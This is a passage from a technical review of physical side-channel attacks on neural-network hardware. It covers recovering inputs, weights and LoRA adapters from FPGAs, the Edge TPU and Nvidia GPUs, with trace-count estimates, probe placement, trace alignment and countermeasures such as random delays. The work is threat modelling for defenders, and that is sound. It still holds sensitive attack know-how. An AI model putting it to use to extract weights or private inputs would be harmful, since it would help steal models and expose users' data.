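Alhalawani and colleagues also used the public weights to generate 2.7 million pairs of prompts and hidden states in software, without measuring anything. A second network trained on these pairs turned the estimated states back into prompts and got the keyword right in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. However, every test prompt was the same instruction to say "hello" and a keyword, with only the keyword changing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an attacker can pick out an expected word, but weak evidence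 that an attacker can recover ordinary prompts.

If the model had been secret, the researchers could not have computed the hidden states for training or the scores for each token. They could still have used a simpler attack, which needs only labelled recordings and recognised the 50 keywords directly from the traces with 97.2% accuracy.

### Recovering an input without the weights

Horváth and colleagues took the same approach in their digit test, which reached 88.6% accuracy without the architecture or weights. They recorded the traces on a ZCU104 and kept 10% of them for testing. On the test traces, the classifier identified 125 of 127 ones but only 60 of 76 nines. The researchers couldn't tell the digits apart by looking at the traces.

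*Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions Through Physical Side Channel* (Liu, van Hoek et al., 2025) describes a general attack called ScaAR. Because an attacker seldom needs the exact input, ScaAR predicts only one private attribute, which was the picture's class in the experiments. The attacker needs a device similar to the target for profiling, but doesn't need to know the weights or any details of the hardware or software.

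ScaAR used one trace per picture on the ZCU104, whose accelerator design is confidential. It identified 92.8% of handwritten digits and 89.4% of CIFAR-10 photographs when the accelerator ran ResNet18, a common image network. Its accuracy was 64.5% on larger photographs processed by SqueezeNet, a smaller network. Each set of pictures had ten classes, so guessing would give 10% accuracy.

When Liu and colleagues removed and remounted the measuring equipment between profiling and attack, accuracy fell only from 84.4% to 80.0%. When they replaced the trained network with an untrained one, the attack failed. This suggests that ScaAR detects the trained network's calculations and not just the chip loading the picture, which is a common concern with leakage tests.

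The result on a Raspberry Pi 3 is harder to believe. ScaAR identified the class of 96.3% of the photographs, although the network it was observing, LeNet5, classified only 72.4% correctly. That gap is very large for a classifier trained on about 9,000 noisy traces, even though a trace may contain information that the network fails to use. Something else in the recordings, such as drift in the equipment between batches, may have revealed the class. A threat model shouldn't rely on the 96.3% figure until someone reproduces it.

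Liu and colleagues' example would also be harder to carry out than their experiments. Their example has an attacker hiding an antenna near a locked phone while the phone labels its stored photos. In the laboratory, they held a probe at a carefully chosen capacitor on a bare board that ran one task at a time.

Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*, tested how well such a classifier transfers. They used FINN to build several accelerators for one network. On CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy ranged from 50.2% for the design with the least folding to 26.6% for the one with the most. They also built four versions that differed only in which FPGA components stored and multiplied the numbers. A classifier trained on one version did little or no better than guessing on the others, reaching at most about 15% accuracy.

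An attacker needs recordings from a device of the same build, but not the weights or the design. Such recordings are much easier to get for a mass-produced camera than for a custom accelerator.

In *Leaking at the Edge* (2026), Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstructed whole images processed by Google's Edge TPU. They recorded the chip's emissions while it processed known images, then trained a generative network to turn the recorded traces into images. The attack worked for several network architectures and shows that sensitive inputs can leak even from a closed commercial accelerator. The FINN experiment suggests that the attacker should run the victim's own network on the profiling device.

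Reconstructed pictures can look more informative than they are, because a generative network can fill in plausible details that the measurement didn't contain. Etim and colleagues also use a generative network, but take care to separate what they recovered from what the network added. Liu and colleagues found an earlier generative attack hard to reproduce on anything more complicated than handwritten digits, because the network tended to produce the same few pictures. A reviewer should therefore ask whether a reconstruction shows the particular face or tumour in the input, or just a typical one.

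Some chips reveal images without weights or profiling. Wilhelmstätter, Stark and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Power Side-Channel Attack on Analog Compute-in-Memory Macro*, measured a chip that multiplies inside its memory and takes its inputs one bit at a time. For each patch of an image, it first processes the lowest bit of every pixel, then the next, up to the eighth. The power it draws in each step depends on how many of those bits are 1. The researchers scaled each of the eight readings to a number aⱼ between 0 and 1 and computed the patch's brightness as

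b = a₀ + 2a₁ + 4a₂ + … + 128a₇.

The attacker has to know the size of the memory array and the order in which it processes bits. Wilhelmstätter and colleagues expect the attacker to learn this by taking apart a sample chip. On a brain scan, the attack's result had a similarity of 0.71 to the original, where 1 means identical.

### When only an adapter is secret

Many companies don't train a model from scratch but adapt an open one with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Instead of changing a large weight matrix W directly, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices:

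W′ = W + B·A.

The base matrix W is public, so only the matrices A and B, together called the adapter, are secret. *Kraken* points out that an attacker therefore needs to extract only a small subset of the weights.

In Llama 3.2 1B, for example, each of the 16 blocks has a query matrix of 2,048 by 2,048, or 4,194,304 weights. If the developer adapts only the query matrices and uses a rank of 8, A has 8 rows of 2,048 values and B has 2,048 rows of 8. That makes 32,768 secret values per block and 524,288 in total, about 0.04% of the model's 1.24 billion parameters. Adapting all seven large matrices in each block raises the total to about 5.6 million, and doubling the rank doubles it. The attacker may not know which matrices the developer adapted or what rank they used.

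Even 524,288 values is about 1,800 times the 288 weights that *Kraken* reports recovering with a probe close to a small GPU. The same paper describes a test on Llama 3.2 1B, but that test targeted single weights of the base model rather than an adapter, and it supplied the seven weights before each one. The attacker also has to work through the blocks in order, because the first block's adapter affects the inputs to the second.

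The count assumes that the chip multiplies by A and B separately. Developers often add B·A to the base weights before shipping the model so that it runs faster. The chip then uses only W′, in which any of the 67 million query weights may differ from the public version. The attacker still doesn't need to recover all of them, because the entries of B·A depend on one another. With a rank of 1, the rows are multiples of one another. If the first row of changes is 2, 4, 6 and the first column is 2, 3, 5, then the second entry in the third row must be 5·4/2 = 10. With a rank of 8, eight rows and eight columns are normally enough to calculate the rest of a matrix.

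In practice, rounding would erase some of the changes, because they are usually small compared with the weights and a 16-bit format can lose a change much smaller than 1% of a weight. The attacker would get a rough version of the adapter, which might still be good enough to use.

A thief may also have easier ways to get an adapter. *LoREnc* (2026), which proposes encrypting base models and adapters, assumes that users can readily inspect the memory of their own devices, which would let them copy an unencrypted adapter. Encryption makes a physical attack more attractive, but *LoREnc* leaves such attacks out of scope. *StolenLoRA* (2025) describes an attacker who starts from the same public base model and trains a substitute on synthetic data. This requires access to the adapted model's outputs, which the buyer of a chatbot device normally has.

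## How precise the measurements must be

Correlation power analysis (CPA) succeeds only if the measured signal follows the prediction for the correct weight closely enough. That depends on the probe's position, the frequencies it picks up, the sampling rate and what else the chip is doing. The correlation coefficient reflects all four and largely determines how many traces the attacker needs.

### How many traces an attack needs

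*Power Analysis Attacks*, a textbook by Mangard, Oswald and Popp, covers how to estimate the number of traces, N. The usual rule is

N ≈ 3 + 8·(z / ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)))²,

where ρ is the correlation between the signal and the correct candidate's prediction, and z reflects how certain the attacker wants to be. With z = 3.719, the correct candidate beats any given wrong one 99.99% of the time, provided the wrong one's true correlation is zero.

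The rule follows from how much a measured correlation r varies by chance. The rescaled value ½·ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) has a variance of about 1/(N − 3). The attacker compares two such values, one for each candidate, so their difference has a variance of 2/(N − 3). Setting the expected difference equal to z standard deviations and solving for N gives the rule.

The table applies it to a camera that runs its network 30 times a second and to a door lock that checks 200 faces a day.

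| Correlation ρ | Traces | Camera | Door lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,750 | 1.5 minutes | 2 weeks |
| 0.01 | 277,000 | 2.6 hours | 3.8 years |
| 0.001 | 27.7 million | 11 days | 380 years |

(The lock's owner could show it faces all day. The last column is for someone who has to wait for other people to use it.)

For small correlations ρ, the number of traces needed, N, is roughly 27.7/ρ², so a correlation ten times weaker requires a hundred times as many traces. *Countermeasures Against Power Analysis* (Nagpal, 2024) gives the same quadratic relation for ciphers that perform their steps in random order.

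Real attacks can need far more traces than the rule gives, because wrong candidates often correlate with the signal too. When Brosch and colleagues attacked a single multiply-accumulate unit on an FPGA, the correct pair of weights had a correlation of about 0.79 and the best wrong pair about 0.77. The rule gives 27 traces for 0.79, but they needed about 20,000. Replacing the logarithm in the rule with the difference between the logarithms for 0.79 and 0.77 gives about 10,600, which is the right order of magnitude. A threat model that calculates N from the correct candidate's correlation alone can therefore overestimate the danger, because its N may be several hundred times too low.

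### Recovering weights from two small GPUs

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to show weights being recovered from a GPU through a physical side channel. The researchers attacked two small Nvidia boards, the Jetson Nano with 128 cores and the Jetson Orin Nano with 1,024. They removed the heatsinks to reach the chips and cooled the boards with an external fan.

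The researchers had to search for a good probe position. On the Jetson Nano, several places on the chip's surface worked, as did a spot between two capacitors in the power supply circuit, which they chose because the probe was easier to position there. On the Orin Nano, the same probe picked up no GPU signal over the chip, but it did pick one up next to some nearby capacitors. A probe for higher frequencies then found usable signals over the chip as well. Scanning a chip with one probe and finding nothing is therefore only weak evidence that the chip doesn't leak.

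Horvath and colleagues saw no leakage unless they took at least 5 billion samples per second. The Jetson Nano's GPU runs at 920 MHz, so this is between five and six samples per clock cycle. They used 10 billion samples per second, and increasing the rate to 20 billion didn't help.

The target was a variant of EfficientNet-B0, a widely used image network, with random weights.

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
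|---|---|---|
| Weight format | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Layers reached | First two | First |
| Traces needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Collecting traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Aligning traces | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Analysis per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

On the Orin Nano, the average was about 300,000 traces, much lower than the maximum. The attacker can reuse one set of traces for many weights and analyse the weights in parallel on several computers.

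It isn't entirely clear how many weights the researchers recovered. Their summary lists 9,564 extracted parameters for the Jetson Nano, but the text describes extracting a kernel from the first two layers, and the graphs show only a few individual weights. Extracting 9,564 parameters at six minutes each would take 40 days on one computer. The 9,564 figure may be the number of parameters that the method could reach.

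The ten days of collection depended more on the setup than on the chip. A trace of the first layer on the Jetson Nano has 400,000 samples and lasts 40 microseconds, so 20 million traces contain only about 13 minutes of signal. If the researchers collected all 20 million in ten days, they averaged 23 traces a second. Most of the time must have gone into other work, such as running the rest of the network and storing eight terabytes of data (at one byte per sample). An attacker with a better setup might need much less time.

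### When parallel work defeats the attack

Brosch and colleagues tested how many units can run in parallel before an attack that measures the whole chip's power fails. They ran their FPGA at only 1 MHz because at higher speeds the capacitors on the supply line blend the power use of consecutive clock cycles. Even under these favourable conditions, with 100,000 traces, they could not recover any weights once eight units ran in parallel. In simulations without noise, the limit was about 15 units.

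In the simulations, the correlation of the correct candidate at the eighth partial sum was roughly

ρ = 0.482·e^(−0.507n) + 0.393,

where n is the number of parallel units. (The formula doesn't fit a single unit, for which it gives 0.68 although the simulated correlation is 1.) As n grows, the correlation levels off at about 0.39. By the rule above, an attacker would then need only about 160 traces.

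The attack fails anyway because some wrong candidates have an even higher correlation. All the units process the same input, so a wrong candidate can match their combined activity better than the correct one does. Recording more traces makes the measured correlations more accurate, but the wrong candidate's correlation remains higher. Setting other inputs to zero doesn't help either, because every unit uses the one input that the attacker needs.

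If every unit had its own independent input, more traces would help. The other units would act as random noise, and n equally active units would reduce the correlation ρ to 1/√n. Assuming no measurement noise, the attacker would need about 1,750 traces with 64 units (ρ = 0.125) and about 113,000 with 4,096 units (ρ ≈ 0.016). Real systolic arrays fall between these two extremes because some of their units share inputs at least part of the time.

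Brosch and colleagues conclude that parallel computation gives an accelerator some built-in protection, and that an attacker would need a probe close enough to pick out a few units (four or fewer on their FPGA). The evidence supports this for whole-chip measurements of designs like theirs, but it doesn't show that GPUs are safe. The attack in *BarraCUDA* worked even though the probe sat between supply capacitors, where it probably picked up much of the GPU's activity. A likely reason is that many of a GPU's threads apply the same weights to inputs from different parts of an image.

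Giving a GPU more work doesn't necessarily add much noise. When Horvath and colleagues had the Orin Nano process 16 images at once instead of one, the first layer ran 14 times as many threads, but the number of traces they needed rose only from about 300,000 to 500,000. The hardware can execute only a limited number of threads at a time, so most of the extra threads run later and make the trace longer.

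### Predicting more of the GPU's activity

In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues returned to the Jetson Orin Nano with a better leakage model. This time the network ran on Tensor Cores, which are circuits for multiplying matrices, and the GPU's clock ran at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz. They photographed the chip's internal structure in infrared light, which passes through silicon, to find the blocks that do the arithmetic. They then placed a probe over these blocks and took 20 billion samples a second.

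A single Tensor Core instruction in this network multiplies each weight by 16 different inputs and updates 16 partial sums. The attack in *BarraCUDA* predicted the bit changes of a single thread's partial sum and treated everything else as noise. The new attack predicts their total,

P = HD(s₁, s₁′) + HD(s₂, s₂′) + … + HD(s₁₆, s₁₆′),

where HD is the Hamming distance, s₁ to s₁₆ are the old partial sums and s₁′ to s₁₆′ are the new ones. If all 16 contributed equally and independently to the signal, this would make the correlation four times as strong and reduce the number of traces by a factor of 16.

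The actual improvement seems to have been smaller. The newer paper gives two averages for the number of traces, 300,000 and 100,000. *BarraCUDA* also reports an average of 300,000 for 8-bit weights, so the higher number may describe the older attack. The new attack would then need about a third as many traces, on a faster chip that does more work in parallel. The newer paper compares its 100,000 traces with the "millions" needed in *BarraCUDA*, but for 8-bit weights that was the worst case.

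A kernel slides across the whole image, so the GPU uses each weight many times during a trace. The researchers used this repetition to further reduce the number of traces needed. They added the readings from two or three of these moments, squared the sum and correlated it with the sum of the predictions. With three moments, the correct value for one weight ranked first after about 10,000 traces. This is a good result for a single weight at a well-chosen spot, so a threat model should use 100,000 as the typical number.

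Horvath and colleagues recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, the most complete result on a GPU so far, but their attack relied on setting three of every four inputs to zero. Not every block of the GPU leaked every weight, so an attacker may also have to move the probe. With four patterns of zeros, eight probe positions and 100,000 traces for each combination, an attacker would need 3.2 million traces, which would take about a day to collect at the speed in *BarraCUDA*.

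### What an antenna picked up from a metre away

The second half of *Kraken* covers an unmodified Nvidia RTX 4090, a large consumer GPU, running Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers placed an antenna 25 cm from the chip, and later 100 cm away with a sheet of glass in between.

The antenna fed a software-defined radio tuned to 2,565 MHz, the GPU's normal boost frequency. The radio removes the carrier wave and records only how its strength changes. It needs just four million samples a second, so it can be much cheaper than an oscilloscope fast enough to record the wave itself. But each sample covers about 640 clock cycles, which blurs the effect of any single multiplication.

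| Target | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Number of generated tokens | One visible block per token in the trace | Recovered |
| Number of prompts processed together | Longer runs for larger batches | Visible effect, but no attempt to infer the number |
| Input | Leakage test with 50,000 traces | Detected |
| One weight | Leakage tests with 300,000 traces | Detected |
| Three weights, with seven others known for each | CPA with 2 million traces, at 100 cm through glass | One of three recovered |

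The leakage tests used favourable conditions. The GPU processed 32 or 128 copies of the same input at once, so any effect of a weight occurred many times. The researchers also aligned the traces at several different points and combined the test results, which makes a value above the threshold more likely to occur by chance.

To attack the three weights, Horvath and colleagues averaged 500 traces for each of 4,000 inputs. Each weight had 5,106 candidates, and the correct one ranked first for one weight, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. By chance, a correct candidate would rank in the top twelve only about once in 425 attempts, so the signal almost certainly depends on the weights. But an attacker who picked the top candidate each time would have got two of the three weights wrong, even with the other seven weights supplied.

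An attacker who doesn't know those seven weights could treat their combined contribution as one unknown 32-bit number and test it together with the target weight, which means about 22 trillion combinations for each weight. The attacker would also have to hold the other seven inputs constant while the eighth varies, which can't be done by choosing text. Horvath and colleagues suggest an attacker might need something like laser fault injection, which requires direct access to the chip. They describe the far-field attack as a proof of concept that isn't yet practical.

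Whether the antenna was in the far field depends on which part of the graphics card was radiating. By the usual formula, the far field begins 2D²/λ from the source, where D is the size of the source and λ is the wavelength, here about 12 cm. The boundary is at about 1 cm if the source is the chip, which is 2.5 cm wide, and at 1.5 m if it is a 30 cm length of the card. The result at 100 cm is the same in both cases, but it's hard to use it to predict how well the attack would work at 5 or 10 metres.

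### Smaller numbers can mean a larger search

Companies often store weights in smaller number formats to save memory and power. This shortens the list of possible values for each weight but can make the attack harder.

*BarraCUDA* shows why. On the Jetson Nano, the researchers considered only 16-bit weights between −5 and 5, which left 35,330 candidates. Its GPU multiplies two pairs of 16-bit numbers at once but keeps a separate running total for each pair, so the attacker can work on one weight at a time. An 8-bit weight has only 256 possible values, but the Orin Nano multiplies four pairs of 8-bit numbers at once and stores only their combined total. Unless the attacker can set inputs to zero, that leaves the 4.3 billion combinations of four weights calculated in the previous section.

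This is why the attack reached the second layer with the larger format but only the first layer with the smaller one. The first layer was easy because the images were greyscale, so each total depended on a single weight. With colour images, each total would depend on three weights, with 16.8 million possible combinations. A chip that added up eight 4-bit products at once would raise the number back to 4.3 billion.

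A longer list of candidates requires more computing but not many more traces. With 256 candidates, the rule above leaves at most about a 2.5% chance that any wrong candidate wins. Keeping the same chance with 35,330 candidates takes about 1.7 times as many traces. With 4.3 billion candidates, it takes about 3.3 times as many traces, while the number of correlations to calculate rises by a factor of almost 17 million.

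An attacker may be able to avoid the larger search in deeper layers. The ReLU function turns many values into zero, so the attacker can record traces for random inputs and keep only those in which three of the four values are zero. The attacker needs the weights of all earlier layers to know which values are zero. If half of all values were zero, independently of one another, one trace in eight would qualify, and the attacker would have to record 2.4 million traces to get 300,000 usable ones. Horvath and colleagues proposed this approach but didn't test it.

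Other parameters may use more bits than the weights. In the 8-bit version, the biases were 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the researchers couldn't search all their possible values.

Horvath and colleagues point out in *Kraken* that converting weights to a smaller format can reveal information about them. Software usually divides the weights into blocks and scales each block so that its largest weight gets the largest possible value. An attacker who knows the block size therefore knows that every block contains such a weight, but not where it is. In a block of 32 eight-bit weights, this removes only about two of the 256 bits of uncertainty if all values are equally likely. This knowledge might be more useful when the measurements fit a set of weights and its double equally well, since doubling the largest weight would push it out of range.

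### When the standard leakage test finds nothing

TVLA compares only averages, so it can miss a difference between two sets of readings that have the same average. If one set is half 4s and half 6s, and the other is half 0s and half 10s, both average 5 and the test detects no difference.

In *Beyond TVLA*, Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026) propose a test, based on the two-sample Anderson–Darling test, that compares the whole distribution of readings. It sorts the readings from both sets into one list and checks how evenly the two sets mix along it. The researchers calculated that a threshold of 11.18 gives the same false-alarm rate at a single point as TVLA's threshold of 4.5.

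They tried both tests on a microcontroller that computed one neuron with 784 weights and shuffled the order of the multiplications in every run. With 25,000 traces per set, the TVLA result mostly stayed close to its threshold, while the new test's result exceeded its threshold more clearly. In one experiment, TVLA found no leak at any of 108,300 points in time, while the new test found leaks at three of them.

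The three points could be false alarms. At this threshold, 108,300 independent points would produce 0.7 false alarms on average, and three or more about 4% of the time. The new test kept exceeding its threshold in all four experiments once there were about 20,000 traces per set, which is better evidence.

Mikulec and colleagues also used the two strongest points from each test in a CPA attack with 50,000 traces. They recovered the exponent of the first weight, the part of a floating-point number that sets its rough size, with the points from the new test but not with those from TVLA. The exponent shows that the weight is between 0.0625 and 0.125 in size, but not its sign or exact value. The attacker knew in advance that the weight was between −0.5 and 0.5 and tested it in steps of 0.0001, which leaves only 14 possible exponents. Finding the right one of 14 exponents for a single weight is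 weak evidence that the new test finds leaks an attacker can use.

The experiment is still a good reason not to rely on TVLA alone. A maker who reports that a shuffled network passed TVLA with 25,000 traces has ruled out less than it may seem. The new test uses the same traces. The experiment also needed little equipment. The microcontroller ran at about 7 MHz, so the researchers could record the traces with a small ChipWhisperer capture board at 15 million samples a second.

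### What an owner, a thief and a visitor can measure

The trace-count rule can also be used in reverse to find the weakest correlation an attacker can use in the time available. The table assumes 30 traces a second, roughly the collection speed in *BarraCUDA*.

| Attacker | Time | Traces | Weakest usable correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | A month | 78 million | 0.0006 |
| Thief who returns the device after a weekend | Two days | 5.2 million | 0.002 |
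| Visitor | An hour | 108,000 | 0.016 |

An attacker who owns the device has enough time to carry out every step in *BarraCUDA*. The equipment is a bigger obstacle, because an oscilloscope that takes ten billion samples a second typically costs tens of thousands of dollars. A company or university laboratory may already have one, and other attackers may be able to rent one. The attacker also has to remove the heatsink without letting the chip overheat. This is realistic for a competitor who wants the first-layer weights of a network on a Jetson. A hobbyist could afford the equipment needed to attack a slow microcontroller.

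A thief who keeps the device has as much time as an owner, as long as it still works away from its usual network and accounts. One who has to return it before anyone notices has less. Two days would be enough to collect the three million traces for the 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano, but not the 20 million for the 16-bit weights on the Jetson Nano. The thief can align and analyse the traces after returning the device, but would have little time to search for a good probe position while holding it, and so would have to find one beforehand on another device of the same model.

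A visitor can't remove a heatsink or hold a probe against the chip, and the correlations available from across a desk are probably much weaker than 0.016. At 30 traces a second, collecting the two million traces used in the far-field experiment would take over 18 hours. A hidden antenna could record for that long, but the visitor would still need the GPU to process each of 4,000 known inputs 500 times. Threat models for offices and shared server rooms can therefore treat a visitor recovering weights as unrealistic for now. They should still assume that someone with a radio and an antenna can count the tokens a model generates, unless a metal enclosure blocks the signal.

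## How exactly the attacker must time the measurements

Correlation power analysis (CPA) compares the attacker's predictions with readings from the same point in every trace, so the chip has to perform the same multiplication at that point in every run. If the multiplication happens earlier or later, the reading comes from some other calculation and only adds noise.

A chip's registers change once per clock cycle, so the attacker must align the traces so that the multiplication falls in the same cycle of each one. This is much easier on a slow chip. At 25 MHz, a cycle lasts 40 nanoseconds, and a timing error of 5 nanoseconds is an eighth of a cycle. On the Jetson Nano, whose GPU runs at 920 MHz, the same error is more than four cycles. *BarraCUDA* lists clock speeds of 24 or 25 MHz for the FPGA attacks by Dubey, Yoshida and Li and their colleagues. Etim and colleagues also slowed their victim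 circuit to 25 MHz, which gave them more sensor readings per pixel, and call this standard practice. An attacker who buys a finished product may be unable to slow its clock.

Small clock errors add up over a trace. In *BarraCUDA*, a trace of the first layer lasts 40 microseconds, and the first weight leaks about 2.5 microseconds after the start. If the clock is 0.01% slow in one run, that weight leaks 0.25 nanoseconds late, which is harmless, but the end of the trace is 4 nanoseconds late, or nearly four cycles.

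### How the recording starts

The table lists five assumptions about timing, from the most favourable to the attacker to the least.

| Assumption | Example | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated traces with one known point per weight | Qaiss and colleagues | A computer, since nobody measures anything |
| A signal wired out of the circuit | Meyers | To have built or changed the circuit |
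| A signal raised by software | *Guess My Weight* | To run their own program on the device |
| A pattern in the measured signal | *BarraCUDA* | A visible start to the computation |
| No trigger | None of the attacks above | Storage, and a way to find each run afterwards |

Qaiss and colleagues deliberately left out alignment to study difficulties that come from the network's arithmetic. Their negative results are convincing because an attack that fails with perfect timing won't succeed with worse timing. Their successes are harder to transfer to a real chip. For example, they recovered a larger network only by choosing, for each weight, the kernel position on the image where the inputs varied most. On a real chip, the attacker would also have to find when the chip processes that position and align the measurements to that moment.

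A simulated signal may also match the real one poorly. When Nešković and colleagues simulated a whole systolic array, their traces had a rank correlation of only 0.27 with the reference power traces, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together.

In *Guess My Weight*, the program on the microcontroller raises a signal just before the network starts, and the targeted multiplication falls within the first 250 clock cycles. By default, the measuring board also supplies the chip's clock, so the recording can't drift relative to the computation. The attack needed a few hundred traces under best-case conditions for both timing and noise.

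The owner of a locked product cannot have either of these aids but can often use a pattern trigger. Kurian and colleagues first set a pin on the Edge TPU's board to mark the start of each run, but the long recordings were slow to collect and poorly aligned. They then added a device that triggers the oscilloscope when the incoming signal matches a stored pattern. The match came after the computation had begun, so they set the recording to start 30 microseconds earlier. To find where each layer began, they slid their reference traces along the target's trace one sample at a time and kept the position with the highest correlation. This works well for recovering an architecture because each layer lasts for thousands of cycles.

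Horvath and colleagues recovered weights with a simpler pattern trigger, which started the oscilloscope recording when the signal rose at the beginning of the first layer. A threat model therefore shouldn't rule out weight recovery just because a product has no trigger pin.

Without a trigger, the attacker has to record continuously. At the sampling rate in *BarraCUDA*, one second of recording takes 10 gigabytes at one byte per sample. If the network runs 30 times a second, the first layer occupies only 0.12% of the recording. Storing millions of runs this way would be impractical, but an attacker could search the recording as it arrives and keep only the relevant parts, which amounts to a pattern trigger.

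### Static and elastic alignment

A trigger lines the traces up roughly, and the attacker corrects the remaining misalignment in software. In static alignment, the attacker takes a short piece of one trace as a reference, finds the shift at which each other trace matches it best, and moves the whole trace by that amount. Suppose the reference trace has peaks at cycles 100 and 200, and another trace has them at 103 and 205. Moving the other trace three cycles earlier lines up the first peak but leaves the second peak two cycles late. Elastic alignment also stretches or compresses the part between the peaks, so that both match.

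Horvath and colleagues found a lot of jitter (variation from run to run in when an operation happens) and could not align many places in the traces at once with static alignment. Elastic alignment could, but it needed careful tuning and a lot of computing, and it weakened the leak. They therefore used it only to find where the weights leak. For the attack, they statically aligned the raw traces around each of those places. Processing 16 images at once instead of one increased the time needed to collect and align the traces on the same board from two days to five.

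Even perfectly aligned traces don't show which cycle belongs to which weight. To find out, the researchers used a profiling device and compared traces in which one weight was fixed with traces in which it varied. This took 30,000 traces for the first weight. They also had to restart part of the GPU's software every time they changed the weight.

On a slow FPGA, an attacker can align individual clock cycles. Wei and colleagues took the typical shape of the power signal during one cycle and marked every place in the trace that matched it. Because the board's wiring smears each cycle's power into the next few, they also fitted a curve to each cycle and subtracted the curve's tail from the cycles that followed.

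All these methods need a pattern that stands out in a single trace. An attacker can't average out the noise before aligning the traces, because averaging misaligned traces also blurs the pattern. An antenna across the room picks up a weaker signal, so the attacker needs more traces and each one is harder to align.

### What a few cycles of uncertainty cost

Suppose that with perfect alignment the correct candidate has a correlation of ρ = 0.01, so nearly all of the variation in the measurements is noise. Now suppose the multiplication is equally likely to occur in any of k = 4 neighbouring cycles.

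If the attacker uses the reading from one fixed cycle, it contains the leak in only a quarter of the runs. The covariance between predictions and readings falls to a quarter, while the standard deviation of the readings hardly changes because it is almost all noise. The correlation becomes

ρ/k = 0.01/4 = 0.0025.

The number of traces is proportional to 1/ρ², so it grows by k² = 16.

The attacker can instead add up the readings from all four cycles. The sum always contains the leak, but it also contains the noise of four cycles. If that noise is independent from one cycle to the next, its variance is four times as large and its standard deviation twice as large. The correlation is then

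ρ/√k = 0.01/2 = 0.005,

and the attacker needs k = 4 times as many traces.

| Method | Correlation | Traces | Time at 30 traces a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect alignment | 0.01 | 277,000 | 2.6 hours |
| Sum over four cycles | 0.005 | 1.1 million | 10 hours |
| One fixed cycle | 0.0025 | 4.4 million | 41 hours |

Summing over too many cycles can be worse than using a single fixed cycle. Compared with perfectly timed measurements, a sum over m cycles needs m times as many traces, even if the leak only ever falls in four of those cycles. If the leak is equally likely to fall in each of the four, a single fixed cycle needs 16 times as many traces, so a sum over more than 16 cycles does worse. A fixed cycle can also be the better choice if the timing is uneven. If the multiplication falls in one particular cycle 70% of the time, using that cycle alone needs 1/0.7², or about two, times as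 many traces.

In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues similarly averaged each trace over three to five clock cycles, which has the same effect as summing, and found that the leak became clearer. They think this is partly because the GPU doesn't always run the targeted instruction in the same cycle.

A few cycles of jitter are therefore a nuisance to an attacker who owns the device, but hundreds of cycles are a serious obstacle. With k = 100, summing would raise the 277,000 traces in the example to 27.7 million, which would take 11 days to record. With k = 1,000, recording would take more than three months.

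### What disturbs the timing in a working device

Some jitter occurs even on a laboratory board that runs nothing else. Horvath and colleagues saw in the frequency spectrum of their traces that the GPU's clock wasn't stable.

Many chips also change their clock speed with the workload. In *Kraken*, the clock of an RTX 4090 stayed at 2,565 MHz when the GPU processed 32 prompts together but rose to 2,865 MHz with 128. An operation 10,000 cycles after the trigger would happen about 0.4 microseconds earlier at the higher speed, a shift of roughly 1,000 cycles. An attacker could sort the traces by clock speed and analyse each group separately if the speed stays constant during a run. With 128 prompts, however, the antenna picked up almost nothing at 2,865 MHz and still detected the leak at 2,565 MHz, so the researchers suspect that the clock jumps between speeds during a run.

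GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, and a scheduler on the chip decides which warp runs next. In the small network that Horvath and colleagues attacked, four warps on each multiprocessor used the same weights with different inputs. If two of these warps swap order in some runs, the attacker compares the prediction for one warp with the signal from the other. This is probably one reason averaging over several cycles helped.

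Other programs running on the device can also disrupt the timing. Horvath and colleagues expect this to matter less on small GPUs, where one layer of a network takes up most of the hardware and other work has to wait until it finishes. A delay before a layer starts doesn't affect the timing if the oscilloscope triggers on the layer itself. An interruption during the layer is worse, but an attacker who controls the device's software can prevent it, as Maji and colleagues did.

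Servers that run language models are probably even harder to attack, though this is inferred from how they work, not measured. Horvath and colleagues kept the number of prompts fixed within each experiment. Many servers add new requests to a batch as soon as others finish, so batch size can change between tokens. In the *Kraken* measurements, larger batches took longer, though not in proportion to their size, and the first token took longer than later ones. On a busy server, a given multiplication would therefore happen at varying times after the start of a token. The attacker could keep only the traces with the most common batch size, but if eight sizes were equally common, 100,000 usable traces would require 800,000 recordings. Even then, the attacker couldn't predict the power used to process other customers' text, which passes through the chip at the same time as the attacker's.

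### Random delays as a defence

A maker can also disturb the timing deliberately. In *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks*, Breier, Jap and colleagues (2023) added a random delay to the activation functions of a network on an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller, to hide the differences in running time that reveal which function the network uses.

They calculated that the delay adds between 2.8% and 11% to the running time of a neuron with 4,096 inputs. The percentage is far higher for small layers, because the delay doesn't get shorter when a neuron has fewer inputs. By their timings, a ReLU neuron with 100 inputs would take about 8.6 milliseconds instead of 2.3.

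To test the defence, Breier and colleagues compared 5,000 running times for a fixed input with 5,000 for random inputs. The t-value stayed below the usual threshold, so the running time no longer appeared to depend on the input. But this test doesn't compare one function with another, and adding delays of the same average length to two functions leaves the difference between their average times unchanged. Without the defence, sigmoid took 0.43 milliseconds longer than ReLU on average. With the defence, the difference over 2,000 runs of each was still 0.41 milliseconds, at least 3.6 times the statistical uncertainty estimated from the range of the measured times. An attacker who averages enough runs could probably still tell ReLU from sigmoid, especially with a second device for comparison.

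The researchers didn't test the defence against an attack on the weights, and it would probably offer little protection there. The delay comes after a neuron has finished its multiplications, so it shifts all of the next neuron's multiplications by the same amount. Aligning the traces separately for each neuron, as Batina and colleagues did in *CSI NN*, should undo the shift.

### Shuffling the multiplications

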